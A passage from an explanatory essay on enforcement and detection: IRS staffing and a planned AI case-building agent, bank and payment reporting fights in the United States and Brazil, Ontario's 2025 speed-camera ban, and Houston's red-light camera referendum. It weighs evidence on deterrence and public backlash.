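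The IRS's AI work also depends on its staff. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and the team overseeing AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff. One official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model for ranking returns, because the audit programme it was meant for might have no one left to carry out the audits. Other officials said that fewer audits mean fewer known outcomes to train the next model on. Without good models, they expected to conduct more audits that find nothing wrong. TIGTA's list of open recommendations shows that it had already advised the agency in 2025 to feed audit results back into its selection models and measure whether the models met their goals.

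The agency also needs people to deal with its mistakes. It held up more than 33 million individual returns during processing in fiscal 2025, including 2.9 million for suspected identity theft and 1 million for other suspected fraud. Most of the holds caused no serious delay, but about 3.6 million taxpayers got their refunds late, after an average of seven weeks if they filed electronically and 14 if they filed on paper. Victims of identity theft waited nearly two years for the IRS to resolve their cases. Software can hold a suspicious refund in seconds, but an honest taxpayer may then need an employee to release it. Meanwhile, the IRS lowered its target for answering phone calls from 85 percent to 70 percent.

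In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the IRS proposes a further net cut of nearly 4,000 employees and warns that "without modernization" it could not keep up its performance with fewer people. But it has also lost about 40 percent of its IT staff, according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026).

AI may come to do more of an examiner's work than these figures suggest. An IRS official said in November 2026 that the agency was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases. Existing models would flag and sort the returns, the agent would build a case, and a person would decide, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026). Current AI models gather and compare documents well enough that the agent could save examiners a lot of time, but it could also produce cases faster than the remaining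 staff can check them. An examiner who only has time to read the agent's summary is unlikely to notice evidence it left out, and the taxpayer would then have to find that evidence and persuade someone at the IRS to look at it.

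## Bank and payment reporting rules in the United States and Brazil

Tax agencies usually expose income such as a builder's cash takings through third-party reporting, which requires banks, employers or platforms to send the authorities data about their customers or workers. Few tools work better. The United States in 2021 and Brazil in 2025 tried to collect more data on the money passing through people's accounts, but both governments backed down after a public outcry.

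### How a second record deters evasion

Suppose a taxpayer cares only about money and is thinking of hiding $1 of tax. If the agency misses it, she keeps the dollar. If the agency finds it, she pays the dollar and a penalty of *F* dollars. Where *d* is the chance of detection, hiding the dollar pays on average when:

*d* < 1 ÷ (1 + *F*)

The American civil penalty for tax fraud is 75 percent, so *F* is 0.75 and a taxpayer gains on average by cheating whenever the chance of detection is below about 57 percent. The chance of detection from audits alone is far lower than that. But the IRS's matching software compares tax returns with the wages that employers report, so wages left off a return are likely to be detected even if the agency has few auditors.

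The IRS's estimates fit this account. *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (Johnson, Rose and Rosenbaum, 2024) puts misreporting at 1 percent of income when third parties report it and also withhold tax, as employers do with wages. The figure is 6 percent with substantial third-party reporting but no withholding, and 55 percent with little or no third-party reporting, as with most income of sole proprietors (people who run an unincorporated business alone).

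The 55 percent figure is less solid than the other two. It comes from random audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS scales up what auditors find because they miss things. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost on sole proprietors' income from $34 billion a year to $80 billion, and IRS officials could not tell whether the method produces estimates that are too high or too low. They also lack the data to separate evasion from honest mistakes. Even before the adjustment, though, auditors found that about 65 percent of sole proprietors had understated their income, by an average of $13,500, while 7.5 percent had overstated it.

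Wages and business profits also differ in ways unrelated to reporting. Profit has to be calculated from a year of receipts and expenses, while a wage is a single number on a form. People who want to cheat on their taxes may also prefer to work for themselves.

A field experiment in Denmark gives better evidence that the fear of detection matters. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) took a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, had half of them thoroughly audited and left the rest unaudited. The following year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters warning them that an audit was either certain or had a 50% chance of happening.

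Evasion was between 0.2 and 0.9 percent for income that third parties also reported and about 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, which summarises an earlier version of the paper. Self-reported income was about 5 percent of all income in the sample but accounted for 87 percent of the evasion that auditors detected. Past audits and warning letters both led people to declare more self-reported income the next year, but neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, where there was little room for cheating anyway.

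The researchers randomised audits and letters but not third-party reporting, so the evidence for its effect still comes from comparing different kinds of income. But the experiment shows that people declare more when they expect to be caught, and third-party reporting makes getting caught much more likely.

### The 2021 proposal for American banks

In May 2021 the US Treasury proposed that banks send the IRS a yearly return on almost every personal and business account. Each return would show the total paid in and the total paid out, with separate figures for physical cash, dealings with foreign accounts and transfers between accounts with the same owner, according to *The Proposed IRS Bank Reporting Requirement* (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Only accounts below a $600 threshold would be exempt. The Treasury expected about $460 billion in extra revenue over ten years.

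Supporters thought this would treat taxpayers more equally. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Ensuring Wealthy Tax Cheats Pay Taxes Owed*, employers already report the wages of nurses and firefighters, while business owners are largely trusted to report their own income. The new data could expose a business that filed no return despite having millions of dollars pass through its accounts, or an owner who claimed large expenses but withdrew very little.

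Unlike a wage, a deposit total does not correspond to any line on a tax return. Suppose two restaurants each declare $350,000 in sales and receive $600,000 in deposits. One has hidden $250,000 of sales, while the other has borrowed $200,000 to refit its kitchen and moved $50,000 from savings. The IRS could have used deposit totals to choose whom to audit, but sending bills based on those totals alone would have repeated the kind of mistake that brought down Robodebt. The Senate committee's document stressed that the IRS would gain no new power to assess tax, and predicted that businesses with flows typical of their industry would face fewer audits.

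On 19 October the Treasury backed a narrower version of the plan, which raised the threshold to $10,000 and excluded wages and government benefits from the calculation. The Treasury described the data as just two numbers per account, the yearly totals in and out. This was less intrusive than the original plan, but without a separate figure for transfers between a customer's own accounts, the IRS would have had more trouble telling the two restaurants apart.

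Nobody outside the negotiations could check how the new threshold would work. Senator Mike Crapo, the senior Republican on the Finance Committee, complained to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen that there was no public text or even a written outline. The published explanations conflicted. The Senate committee gave the example of a person with a paycheck and $9,000 in rent, whose account banks would not have to report. According to Roll Call's *Manchin* (2021), a salaried person who received and spent an extra $5,000 would reach the threshold, because the money would count both when it was deposited and when it was spent.

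### The campaign by banks and their customers

The American Bankers Association (ABA) and the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) noticed the plan within weeks of its publication. Bank lobbying usually concerns technical rules that customers never hear of, but this time the banks enlisted their customers. By late autumn the ABA had generated more than 500,000 letters to Congress, and the ICBA about 700,000 messages, according to American Banker's *Customers were banks' best allies in fight against IRS reporting measure*. Credit unions, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business joined them. A group of Republican state treasurers and auditors wrote to the administration to protest.

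In the House, 202 Republicans also opposed the tax reporting proposal. A letter from 21 House Democrats may have mattered more, because their party could lose only a few votes and still pass it. Vixio's *U.S. Drops Massive Tax Reporting Proposal* also cites a poll in which 67 percent of voters wanted the provision dropped, though by then they had been hearing about it for months, mostly from its opponents.

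Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia whose vote the party needed in an evenly divided Senate, made the decisive objection. On 26 October he said that even a $10,000 threshold was too intrusive and that President Biden agreed with him. By then the Treasury expected the plan to raise only $200 billion to $250 billion. In November the House passed its spending bill without the reporting plan, by 220 votes to 213. ICBA's *House passes spending bill without IRS reporting plan* (2021) credited the association's own #KeepMyBankingPrivate campaign.

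That autumn, Congress did pass new third-party reporting rules for cryptocurrency brokers, estimated to raise $28 billion, in a separate infrastructure law. Far fewer people used cryptocurrency than had bank accounts, and the rules were a small part of a popular bill about roads and bridges.

### Payment apps and the enforcement money

A lower threshold for payment apps and online marketplaces did become law, in March 2021. Previously, companies such as PayPal and eBay had to report a seller to the IRS only if the seller took in more than $20,000 in over 200 transactions. The new law required a report on anyone who received more than $600 for goods or services, regardless of the number of sales. The IRS then issued three notices delaying or softening the change, according to its *Reporting requirements*. In 2025 Congress retroactively restored the old threshold, so the $600 rule never took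 full effect.

Online marketplaces had reasonably lobbied against the $600 reporting threshold. Someone who sells a sofa for $900 after paying $1,500 for it has made no taxable profit, but would have received a tax form anyway. The restored rule instead misses some large sellers. Marketplaces must report only sellers who exceed both $20,000 and 200 sales in a year, so they don't have to report one who takes in $60,000 from 150 sales of $400 each. Congress could have picked a figure between $600 and $20,000, as the IRS did when it used $5,000 as a transitional threshold for 2024.

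The Inflation Reduction Act gave the IRS $79.4 billion, including more than $45 billion for enforcement. Republicans campaigned against what they called an army of 87,000 new agents. That number came from a Treasury estimate of all the staff the IRS might hire over a decade, many of them to answer phones or replace retiring employees. In January 2023, the new Republican majority in the House voted to cancel most of the money.

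That bill did not pass the Senate, but budget deals had much the same effect. Congress took back $1.4 billion in 2023, $20.2 billion in 2024, $20.2 billion in 2025 and $11.7 billion in early 2026, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot* (2026). Of the total, $41.8 billion came from enforcement funding, which had $85 million left by March 2026. The IRS had also used about $5.1 billion of the 2022 money for normal running costs that its ordinary budget did not cover.

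These cuts lose the government money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the $11.7 billion cut would reduce revenue by $38.6 billion over a decade. But few voters notice when the IRS fails to collect someone else's taxes. In the autumn of 2026 Congress blocked a second cut of similar size, but only until a stopgap budget expires on 11 December, according to The Tax Adviser's *Congress approves funding bill that maintains IRS budget*. A bill by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Suzan DelBene would restore the lost funding.

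The effect of the cuts on compliance will be hard to see. The IRS has not released the update of its tax gap estimates due in autumn 2025, and its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are. Barry Johnson, who was the IRS's chief data officer when it published the last set, argues in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that Bisignano can review the method without delaying the estimates.

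### Brazil's Pix rule

Pix is an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020. It is free for individuals, and most Brazilian adults use it, including street vendors who might once have taken only cash.

Brazilian banks had for years reported customers' monthly totals to the federal tax authority, the Receita Federal, when those totals passed a threshold. Many of the newer financial technology firms that offer accounts and payments had no such duty. In September 2024 the Receita issued Normative Instruction 2,219, which extended the duty to these firms from 1 January 2025 and raised the thresholds for everyone. The reports would contain only totals, without listing individual payments, naming the other party or showing which money had moved by Pix.

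| | Monthly threshold, individuals | Monthly threshold, companies | Who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2024 | R$2,000 | R$6,000 | Banks |
| 1 to 15 January 2025 | R$5,000 | R$15,000 | Banks and payment firms |
| After the withdrawal | R$2,000 | R$6,000 | Banks |
| From 29 August 2025 | R$2,000 | R$6,000 | Banks and payment firms |

In early January, a false claim that the government was going to tax Pix spread on social media. The rule imposed no tax, but the story was easy to believe because Brazil had taxed bank transactions until 2007, and the previous government's economy minister had wanted to introduce a similar tax on digital payments. Fraudsters sent people fake bills for the supposed tax.

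On 14 January Nikolas Ferreira, a right-wing congressman with a huge online following, posted a video that drew hundreds of millions of views. He said that Pix would not be taxed but that he would not be surprised if it were later, and he reminded viewers of other taxes they had been told not to expect. He mainly argued that the government would monitor struggling informal workers as though they were large-scale tax evaders.

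Officials had spent days denying that there was a Pix tax, but this did not address the argument about surveillance and trust. The next day the government withdrew the rule and issued a decree confirming that Pix would stay free and untaxed. The finance minister, Fernando Haddad, blamed the withdrawal on lies about the rule. But withdrawing it may have persuaded some people that the false rumour of a tax was true.

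Ferreira's point about informal workers matters because nearly 40 percent of Brazilian workers are informal. A street vendor might receive R$6,000 a month through Pix, spend R$4,500 of it on stock and live on the remaining R$1,500, too little to owe income tax. Under the January rule, a payment firm would have reported the vendor's account. If the Receita had treated the total as income, it would have accused someone who owed nothing. The Receita said it had no interest in pursuing such people, but the rule's only protection for them was the reporting threshold.

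On 28 August 2025 police, prosecutors and tax officials launched Operation Carbono Oculto ("Hidden Carbon"), a series of raids on a network that allegedly laundered money through fuel companies for the Primeiro Comando da Capital, Brazil's largest criminal organisation. Investigators said that one fintech had acted as the network's parallel bank and handled more than R$46 billion between 2020 and 2024. The fintech pooled its customers' money in accounts under its own name at ordinary banks, so the banks' reports did not show whose money it was.

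The next day the Receita put fintechs under the same reporting duties as banks, with lower thresholds than the ones the government had abandoned in January. This time it presented the rule as a measure against organised crime that merely closed a loophole, and the rule met far less resistance.

### What drove the opposition

Providers' costs mattered in the American bank campaign. In *Charge and Response*, a rebuttal sheet from the credit unions' trade association, NAFCU, lenders complained that they would have to build new systems, which would be especially expensive for small institutions that rely on outside vendors. Supporters answered that banks already print the totals they would have to report on customers' statements, and that the plan would cost almost nothing. Neither side could cite a published cost estimate. Banks had the concentrated interest and standing organisation that Olson's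 theory predicts, but their costs are unlikely to have moved a million customers to write to Congress.

Privacy concerns did motivate customers. Paul Merski, the ICBA's chief lobbyist, said the turning point "strategically" came when customers began to see the plan as a privacy issue. His remark suggests that the banks knew which argument would work, but it doesn't show that customers' worries were insincere. The bankers' association says that customers had begun asking about the plan before banks contacted them. Minority-owned banks reported that some customers distrusted the government enough to consider closing their accounts.

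The opponents also had good arguments. The plan would have collected data on millions of compliant people to find a minority of evaders, and NAFCU pointed out that account flows are often not income, so honest owners might have to pay an accountant to explain the difference. GAO had found that outdated computers limited the IRS's use of the reports it already received. The credit unions also doubted that the IRS could keep the data safe. In June 2021 the news organisation ProPublica had begun publishing details from very rich Americans' tax records, which an IRS contractor had stolen.

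Business groups urged the IRS to concentrate on people it already suspected, but without a second record to compare with a tax return, the agency often has no grounds for suspicion. Lawmakers briefly considered covering only people with incomes above $400,000. That proposal had a similar flaw, because anyone who hid enough income would escape a rule that applied only to high reported incomes. When the IRS audited a random sample of taxpayers who had reported losses or no income, about 37 percent belonged in a higher income bracket.

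False information contributed to the backlash in both countries. Charles Rossotti, a former IRS commissioner who backed the American plan, said the banks had "utterly misrepresented" it, and that letters they drafted for customers implied the government would get all their private banking details. Isaac Boltansky, a financial analyst who found some of the banks' arguments compelling, also thought the claims about spying were unfair. The Treasury made such claims easier to spread by not publishing legislative text. In Brazil, the rumour spread even though the text was public.

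The evidence is thinnest for the role of tax evaders themselves. There is no good evidence that they organised or paid for the US campaign, although those who would have paid the $200 billion or more that the Treasury expected had strong reason to oppose the plan, and would not have lobbied openly as evaders. The same is true in Brazil. After the August raids, the head of the Receita, Robinson Barreirinhas, said that the January falsehoods had helped organised crime. The fintechs' exemption did benefit criminals, but that does not show that criminals were involved in the campaign to keep it.

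A narrower rule might have made opponents' motives clearer. If Congress had offered to cover only business accounts with large flows, ordinary customers' privacy would have been a much weaker objection, and anyone still opposed would have needed another reason. Events in Brazil came closer to such a test. If Brazilians had mainly objected to the tax authority seeing their monthly totals, they would have had at least as much reason to protest in August as in January. Most did not protest in August, which suggests that fear of a tax and distrust of the government's denials had mattered more than the reporting itself. Ferreira's followers may also have been less willing to defend fintechs in the week that police raided one.

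## Ontario's ban on speed cameras

A speed camera measures the offence itself, whereas bank totals give a tax agency only a clue about what someone owes. Ontario, Canada's most populous province, had more than 700 speed cameras when its government banned them on 14 November 2025. Researchers had found that the cameras cut speeding near Toronto schools by 45 percent, and speeds rose again after the ban. Premier Doug Ford objected to the fines and denied that the cameras slowed drivers down.

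### How the programme worked

A Liberal government legalised the cameras in 2017, and Ford's Progressive Conservative government issued the regulations in 2019 that let municipalities start using them. Municipalities could use them only in school zones and "community safety zones", which are stretches of road where speeding fines double.

Each camera measured the speed of passing vehicles and photographed those above the limit. An officer reviewed the image before the municipality mailed a ticket to the vehicle's registered owner. According to the City of Toronto, the owner had to pay no matter who had been driving, but the ticket carried no demerit points and did not affect anyone's driving record. An owner who had only lent out the car could therefore be fined even if the camera had measured its speed correctly.

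Each payment included a provincial surcharge. Municipalities used the rest to run the programme, and Niagara Region had to spend any surplus on road safety, according to its *Automated Speed Enforcement*. Other municipalities were also meant to do so under provincial guidelines, though Ford alleged that the money was going into general coffers, according to Unpublished's *Doug Ford vs. speed cameras*. Toronto's fines paid for 911 school crossing guards and 18 traffic police officers. London, a mid-sized Ontario city with seven cameras, had a small surplus in 2024. It took in more than C$450,000 and had C$105,088 left after expenses, XFM News reported.

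Toronto began with 50 cameras in January 2020, had 75 by 2023 and doubled that to 150 in early 2025. More than 40 municipalities eventually had speed cameras, according to the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*.

### The SickKids study

The best evidence on the cameras' effect comes from a study published in July 2025 by Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) and Toronto Metropolitan University. It covered 250 school zones where the city had stationed mobile cameras for several months at a time between July 2020 and December 2022. The number of speeding vehicles fell by 45 percent, and the number going at least 20 km/h over the limit fell by 88 percent, according to SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*.

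SickKids' *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023), an earlier report by the same team, describes the method. Before the cameras arrived, the city measured speeds with rubber tubes laid across the road, usually for two or three weekdays. The cameras then recorded the speeds of about 114 million vehicles. To check that the change of instrument had not produced the result, the city used both at once at 23 sites and got nearly identical speeds. The researchers had earlier measurements for 204 of the 250 sites, and they adjusted for the type of road, speed limit, season and part of the city. On 44 other streets that were about to get cameras, drivers were still speeding almost as much as before, so a general change in driving habits is an unlikely explanation.

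The 45 percent is a relative reduction. On streets with a 40 km/h limit, the share of vehicles over the limit fell from 52 percent to 29 percent with cameras in place.

The team's two publications differ on what happened after a camera moved elsewhere. The 2025 study found that speeding returned to its previous level. The 2023 report, using 39 sites measured four to six weeks after removal, found that some of the effect remained. On 40 km/h streets in that group, about 48 percent of vehicles were speeding before the cameras arrived, 29 percent while they were there and 43 percent afterwards, so most of the reduction disappeared within six weeks.

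### The "cash grab"

Toronto issued 628,165 camera tickets between 1 January 2025 and the ban, while the police's dedicated traffic safety team wrote about 14,500 speeding tickets that year (Marshall, 2026, *One more sign should do it…*). The camera fines came to about C$40 million in 2024 and had passed C$45 million by September 2025 (Casey and Jones, 2025, *Ontario plans to ban speed cameras; Ford frames move as affordability measure*). The suburb of Vaughan issued 30,000 tickets in three weeks, and its council then voted to end the programme.

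A notorious speed camera on Toronto's Parkside Drive led to 65,000 tickets and nearly C$7 million in fines, or a little over C$100 each, according to the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Protecting Taxpayers by Banning Municipal Speed Cameras* (2025). Global News' *Ontario region expects to generate $9.8M from speed enforcement cameras in 2025* (2025) reported that by September 2025 vandals had cut the camera down seven times in a year. Vandals elsewhere damaged 16 cameras in one night.

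Ford spent that September calling the cameras a "cash grab". He argued that they would issue no tickets if they worked, according to The Canadian Press' *Ontario plans to ban speed cameras; Ford frames move as affordability measure* (2025). But a camera can reduce speeding and still issue many tickets. If 10,000 vehicles pass a camera each day and the share that are speeding falls from 52 percent to 29 percent, there would be 2,300 fewer speeding vehicles a day, but the camera could still photograph 2,900. Toronto's ticket numbers also rose because the city had just doubled its cameras. By contrast, York Region's *Data shows Automated Speed Enforcement making a difference on Regional roads* reports that penalties had fallen by 35 percent since January.

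The province also complained that drivers could get a ticket for going 1 km/h over the limit. But Toronto cannot have fined most drivers who were slightly over. The cameras in the SickKids evaluation recorded roughly 36 million speeding vehicles in two and a half years, far more than the number of tickets the city issued.

Twenty-two mayors and municipal officials wrote to the government on 2 October. Municipalities asked it to keep the cameras in school zones under tighter provincial rules, according to The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed*. A Liberal legislator said that the province's police chiefs had "begged" the government to keep the cameras. Ontario's four associations of public school boards also objected. Andrew Howard, the SickKids surgeon who led the study, called speed the most important factor in pedestrian injuries.

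The government put the ban in a large bill to cut red tape, which it introduced on 20 October, the legislature's first day back after an extended break. The bill passed ten days later without public hearings, according to Refdesk.ca, which cites the news channel CP24.

Opponents of the cameras mostly objected to detection. Ford did not claim that the cameras misread speeds, and he turned down an offer to keep them only near schools, where the safety case was strongest. But some drivers complained about fairness, especially the delay before a ticket arrived.

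### Two surveys

Ontario's drivers did have a standing motoring association, CAA South Central Ontario, with 2.6 million members, but it supported the cameras. It surveyed 1,500 drivers in March 2025. *CAA study finds more drivers are slowing down for speed cameras* (2025) reports that 73 percent supported cameras in places such as school zones. Nearly a quarter had received a camera ticket, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 46 percent avoided roads with cameras.

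The Angus Reid Institute, a polling foundation, asked 853 Ontario adults about the ban some two weeks after it took effect. Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025) breaks down the answers by how people had voted in that year's provincial election:

| | Right move | Wrong move | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Conservative (Ford's party) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| New Democratic Party | 23% | 69% | 7% |
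| Liberal | 21% | 67% | 12% |
| All respondents | 38% | 49% | 14% |

One of the two surveys asked drivers about cameras in places such as school zones, and the other asked all adults about banning every camera, so they do not show that support fell from 73 percent to 49 percent. A person could consistently want cameras outside schools and welcome their removal from wide suburban roads.

Ford's own voters approved of the ban by two to one, which helps explain why he could go ahead with it even though more people opposed it than supported it. It is less clear whether those voters already disliked the cameras or took their view from him, because Angus Reid polled after he had campaigned against the cameras for weeks, and the earlier survey did not report results by party.

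### Speeds after the ban

The ban works as a natural experiment because it ended all camera tickets on the same day, for reasons unrelated to how fast people were driving on any particular street. Toronto had planned three-day speed measurements at 147 former camera sites and had usable results from 104 of them by June 2026. City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) gives the figures behind this table:

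| Speed limit | Sites | Any amount over the limit: before → after | 11 km/h or more over: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 37.5% → 71.1% | 4.8% → 19.3% |
| 40 km/h | 53 | 19.2% → 38.6% | 1.5% → 5.5% |
| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 15.9% → 41.5% | 1.6% → 7.8% |
| All | 104 | 20.4% → 43.8% | 2.0% → 8.1% |

Speeds rose at 101 of the 104 sites, according to CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026). The 85th percentile speed, which 85 percent of vehicles do not exceed, went up by an average of 4.8 km/h.

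Ottawa's results suggest that drivers took time to adjust. At six of the city's original camera sites, the share of drivers obeying the speed limit rose from 16 percent before the cameras were installed to 87 percent after four years. Compliance fell to 62 percent a week after the cameras were removed and to 41 percent after twelve weeks, Global News reported.

Brampton, a city west of Toronto, kept its 185 cameras running as sensors after the ban. In the first week, they counted 71,258 vehicles going more than 11 km/h over the limit, compared with 31,581 before the ban. The city used the same cameras for both counts, so a change in measurement cannot explain the increase.

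Before the ban, by contrast, Niagara found that speeds stayed low after cameras left a site. Drivers there may have kept slowing down in case a camera had returned, as sometimes happened, but after the ban they had no reason to.

Later reports also found faster driving, but they cover fewer places. *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the number of vehicles doing at least 60 km/h on Parkside Drive, where the limit is 40, had risen by more than 500 percent by July 2026. The count comes from a city speed sign, but a residents' group that campaigns for safer driving published it, and the street was well known for speeding. *Concerns grow as speeds increase at former Ottawa photo radar camera spot* (Marano, 2026) reported faster driving at a former Ottawa site in August.

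None of these comparisons has a control group, because camera tickets ended everywhere in Ontario at once. Some of Toronto's measurements after the ban were also taken in a different season from those before it. But neither problem is likely to explain a doubling of speeding in several cities at about the same time.

### Why deaths cannot settle the argument yet

Toronto had 25 fatal collisions from December 2025 to May 2026. In the same months of the previous four years, when the cameras were running, it had 25, 16, 21 and 17, an average of about 20. If the average were still 20, chance alone would produce 25 or more in about one year out of six. CP24 compared the 25 deaths after the ban with only the previous three years, leaving out 2021–22, when 27 people died.

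A citywide total would be a poor test even with more years of data. Only two of the 25 collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. The 2023 SickKids report cites a World Health Organization estimate that each extra 1 km/h of average speed raises the risk of a fatal collision by 4 to 5 percent. If average speeds near the old cameras rose by 4.8 km/h, the risk there would be 20 to 25 percent higher. That would add less than one fatal collision near those sites in six months, which is too small a change to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the citywide total.

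Evidence on injuries therefore has to come from longer studies elsewhere. In Barcelona, speed cameras reduced injury collisions by 27 percent over two years but had no effect on arterial roads, according to *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions*. York Region reports that serious injuries at its camera sites fell from an average of 39 a year to 8. That drop probably overstates the cameras' effect if the region, like Toronto, chose sites with bad collision records, because such sites tend to improve after an unusually bad period even without cameras. The higher speeds since the ban will probably cause more injuries, but Ontario does not yet have the data to show how many.

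### The government's reasons

Ford complained that the cameras punished drivers "weeks after the fact" instead of stopping them at the time (CP24, 2025). This is a fair complaint about the individual driver's experience, since someone who speeds past a new camera on the way to work could collect ten tickets, worth about C$1,000, before the first one arrives. But the cameras still deterred speeding despite the delay. Signs warned drivers about each camera, and most slowed down without ever getting a ticket there.

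The cost-of-living argument is weaker because drivers could avoid the fines by keeping to the limit, though the fines were a real expense, especially for poorer drivers. The ban also moved costs from people who speed to taxpayers. The province set up a C$210 million fund for speed bumps, roundabouts, signs and policing. Ottawa, which had been collecting about C$15 million a year from its cameras, can get up to C$23.8 million from the fund, just over a year and a half of lost revenue. The city has cut its 2026 budget for road safety projects from C$15 million to C$7.5 million.

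The government has a stronger case on road design. A speed bump slows every driver immediately, at any hour, without fining anyone. Transport minister Prabmeet Sarkaria said that it works "one hundred per cent of the time". Linda Rothman, the SickKids study's senior author, also wants permanent changes to roads, partly because speeds rose when cameras were removed. In *Q&A with Dr. Linda Rothman on Automated Speed Enforcement (ASE) in Toronto* (2025), an interview with the injury-prevention charity Parachute, she recommends combining these changes with cameras.

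The speed measurements since the ban do not show whether the government's alternative works, because much of it was not yet in place. The province released only C$42 million immediately, and Ottawa was still putting up the required new signs five months later. Toronto's council asked for C$210 million for its own streets, as much as the province had set aside for all municipalities. The results are evidence against banning the cameras before their replacements were ready. Ontario could have let each camera keep issuing tickets until the speed bumps meant to replace it were installed.

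### Could the programme have survived?

Toronto considered changes before the ban. Anthony Perruzza, a councillor who called the cameras a speed trap, proposed exploring warnings for first-time offenders at new cameras. The council defeated his motion but approved larger signs, Narcity reported. The council also asked staff whether the city could limit how many tickets a driver received before the first one arrived.

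Staff found in July 2025 that this limit would cost about C$32,000 to set up and about C$520,000 in lost revenue each time the mobile cameras moved, according to CP24 (2025). Of the 94,243 tickets from the first month of enforcement at 150 locations, only about 5,800 went to repeat offenders. The city could have removed one of the most reasonable complaints for a small fraction of its income from fines. Mayor Olivia Chow later accepted that the criticism had merit and recommended that drivers get no second fine for seven days after the first, though that would not help much if tickets took weeks to arrive.

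Replacing fines with warnings would have weakened the programme. In early 2020 Toronto ran its first cameras for several months without issuing fines, and for part of that time it sent owners warning letters. On 40 km/h streets, the share of vehicles over the limit fell only from 49 percent to 45 percent before ticketing, then to about 28 percent once it began. The share going more than 10 km/h over fell from 14 percent to 8 percent and then to 4 percent. Warnings seem to have had some effect on the fastest drivers but little on the rest, although the pandemic reduced traffic during those months, which makes the comparison less reliable. A single warning before the first fine would have kept most of the deterrent.

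Using the fine revenue differently might have done more to answer Ford. Rothman recommends that cities publish how they spend it, as Guelph and Niagara did. Toronto spent much of it on crossing guards, which is easy to defend as a safety measure but made their funding depend on drivers continuing to speed. If the city had instead divided C$45 million equally among its roughly three million residents, each would have received about C$15 a year, and careful drivers would have gained money. The crossing guards would then have needed funding from ordinary taxes.

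By October 2025 such changes were probably too late, since the government had already rejected the mayors' offer of a smaller, more tightly regulated programme. They would have had a better chance at the start of the year, before Toronto doubled its cameras and the Parkside Drive totals drew national coverage. Even then, they would not have satisfied people who wanted to keep driving at 55 km/h in a 40 km/h zone.

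## Traffic cameras in the United States, France and London

Ontario's government, which had a legislative majority, banned the province's cameras. In Houston, voters removed red-light cameras through a referendum instead. A bribery case discredited Chicago's red-light cameras, and French protesters wrecked hundreds of speed cameras. London's emission cameras stayed in place despite vandalism and a by-election defeat.

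### Houston: removal by referendum

A red-light camera photographs vehicles that enter an intersection after the light has turned red. Houston installed 66 of them in 2006 and 2007. By 2010 the city had issued about 800,000 tickets of $75 each and collected about $44 million. Residents who saw the cameras mainly as a way for the city to raise money organised a referendum that November, and voters chose by 53 percent to 47 to remove the cameras. The police, the mayor's office and most of the city council had wanted to keep them.

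Houston switched the cameras off at once, although its contract with the company that ran them lasted until 2014. In July 2011 a judge ruled that the city had breached the contract, and the cameras briefly came back on. The council repealed the law that authorized them a month later.

In *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (2017), the economists Gallagher and Fisher used the vote to test whether the cameras had made intersections safer. Studies of new cameras tend to exaggerate their benefits, as York Region's injury figures may do, because cities choose sites with unusually bad crash records. Houston seems to have chosen its sites largely on crash numbers from 2003. In San Antonio, which never had cameras, crashes at the 66 most dangerous intersections in 2003 had fallen by about half by 2010, much as they did at Houston's camera sites. The referendum avoided this problem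 because it ended enforcement at every site on the same day, regardless of the site's recent crash record.

The economists compared the change in crashes at camera intersections with the change at similar Houston intersections that had never had a camera. They repeated the comparison with camera intersections in Dallas, which kept its programme:

| Change after removal | Compared with other Houston intersections | Compared with Dallas camera intersections |
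|---|---|---|
| Angle crashes | +26% | About zero |
| All other crashes | −18% | −28% |
| All crashes | −3%, not statistically significant | −17%, not statistically significant |

Red-light cameras are meant to prevent angle crashes, in which one car hits the side of another, but only about 32 of every 100 crashes at these intersections were angle crashes. A 26 percent rise in angle crashes therefore adds about 8 crashes, and an 18 percent fall in the other 68 removes about 12.

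Gallagher and Fisher attribute the opposite changes to how drivers respond to the threat of a fine. A driver who would have gone through a late yellow light brakes hard to avoid a ticket, and the car behind may hit theirs. Most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before cross traffic has started moving, so stopping them prevents fewer collisions than one would expect from the number of violations.

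The study supports the Houston critics on an important point. It found no sign that the city's cameras reduced crashes overall, even though they detected violations correctly and earlier research had shown that such cameras reduce red-light running. The critics would have wanted even an error-free system removed, so they opposed detection itself, but they had a good argument. The city had promised safety and could show only fewer violations. That does not prove officials cared only about revenue, since they could have sincerely believed the earlier studies.

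The effect on injuries is less certain. Angle crashes injure people more often than other crashes do, so harm could change even if the total number of crashes did not. The study's main estimates suggest that injuries fell after the cameras were removed, and that the programme had cost the city more than it was worth. But serious injuries are rare enough that the data are also compatible with a worthwhile programme. The estimates for each crash type also depend on the choice of comparison sites. When the study matched intersections on their records from before the cameras were installed, angle crashes rose by 10 percent and other crashes fell by 9 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

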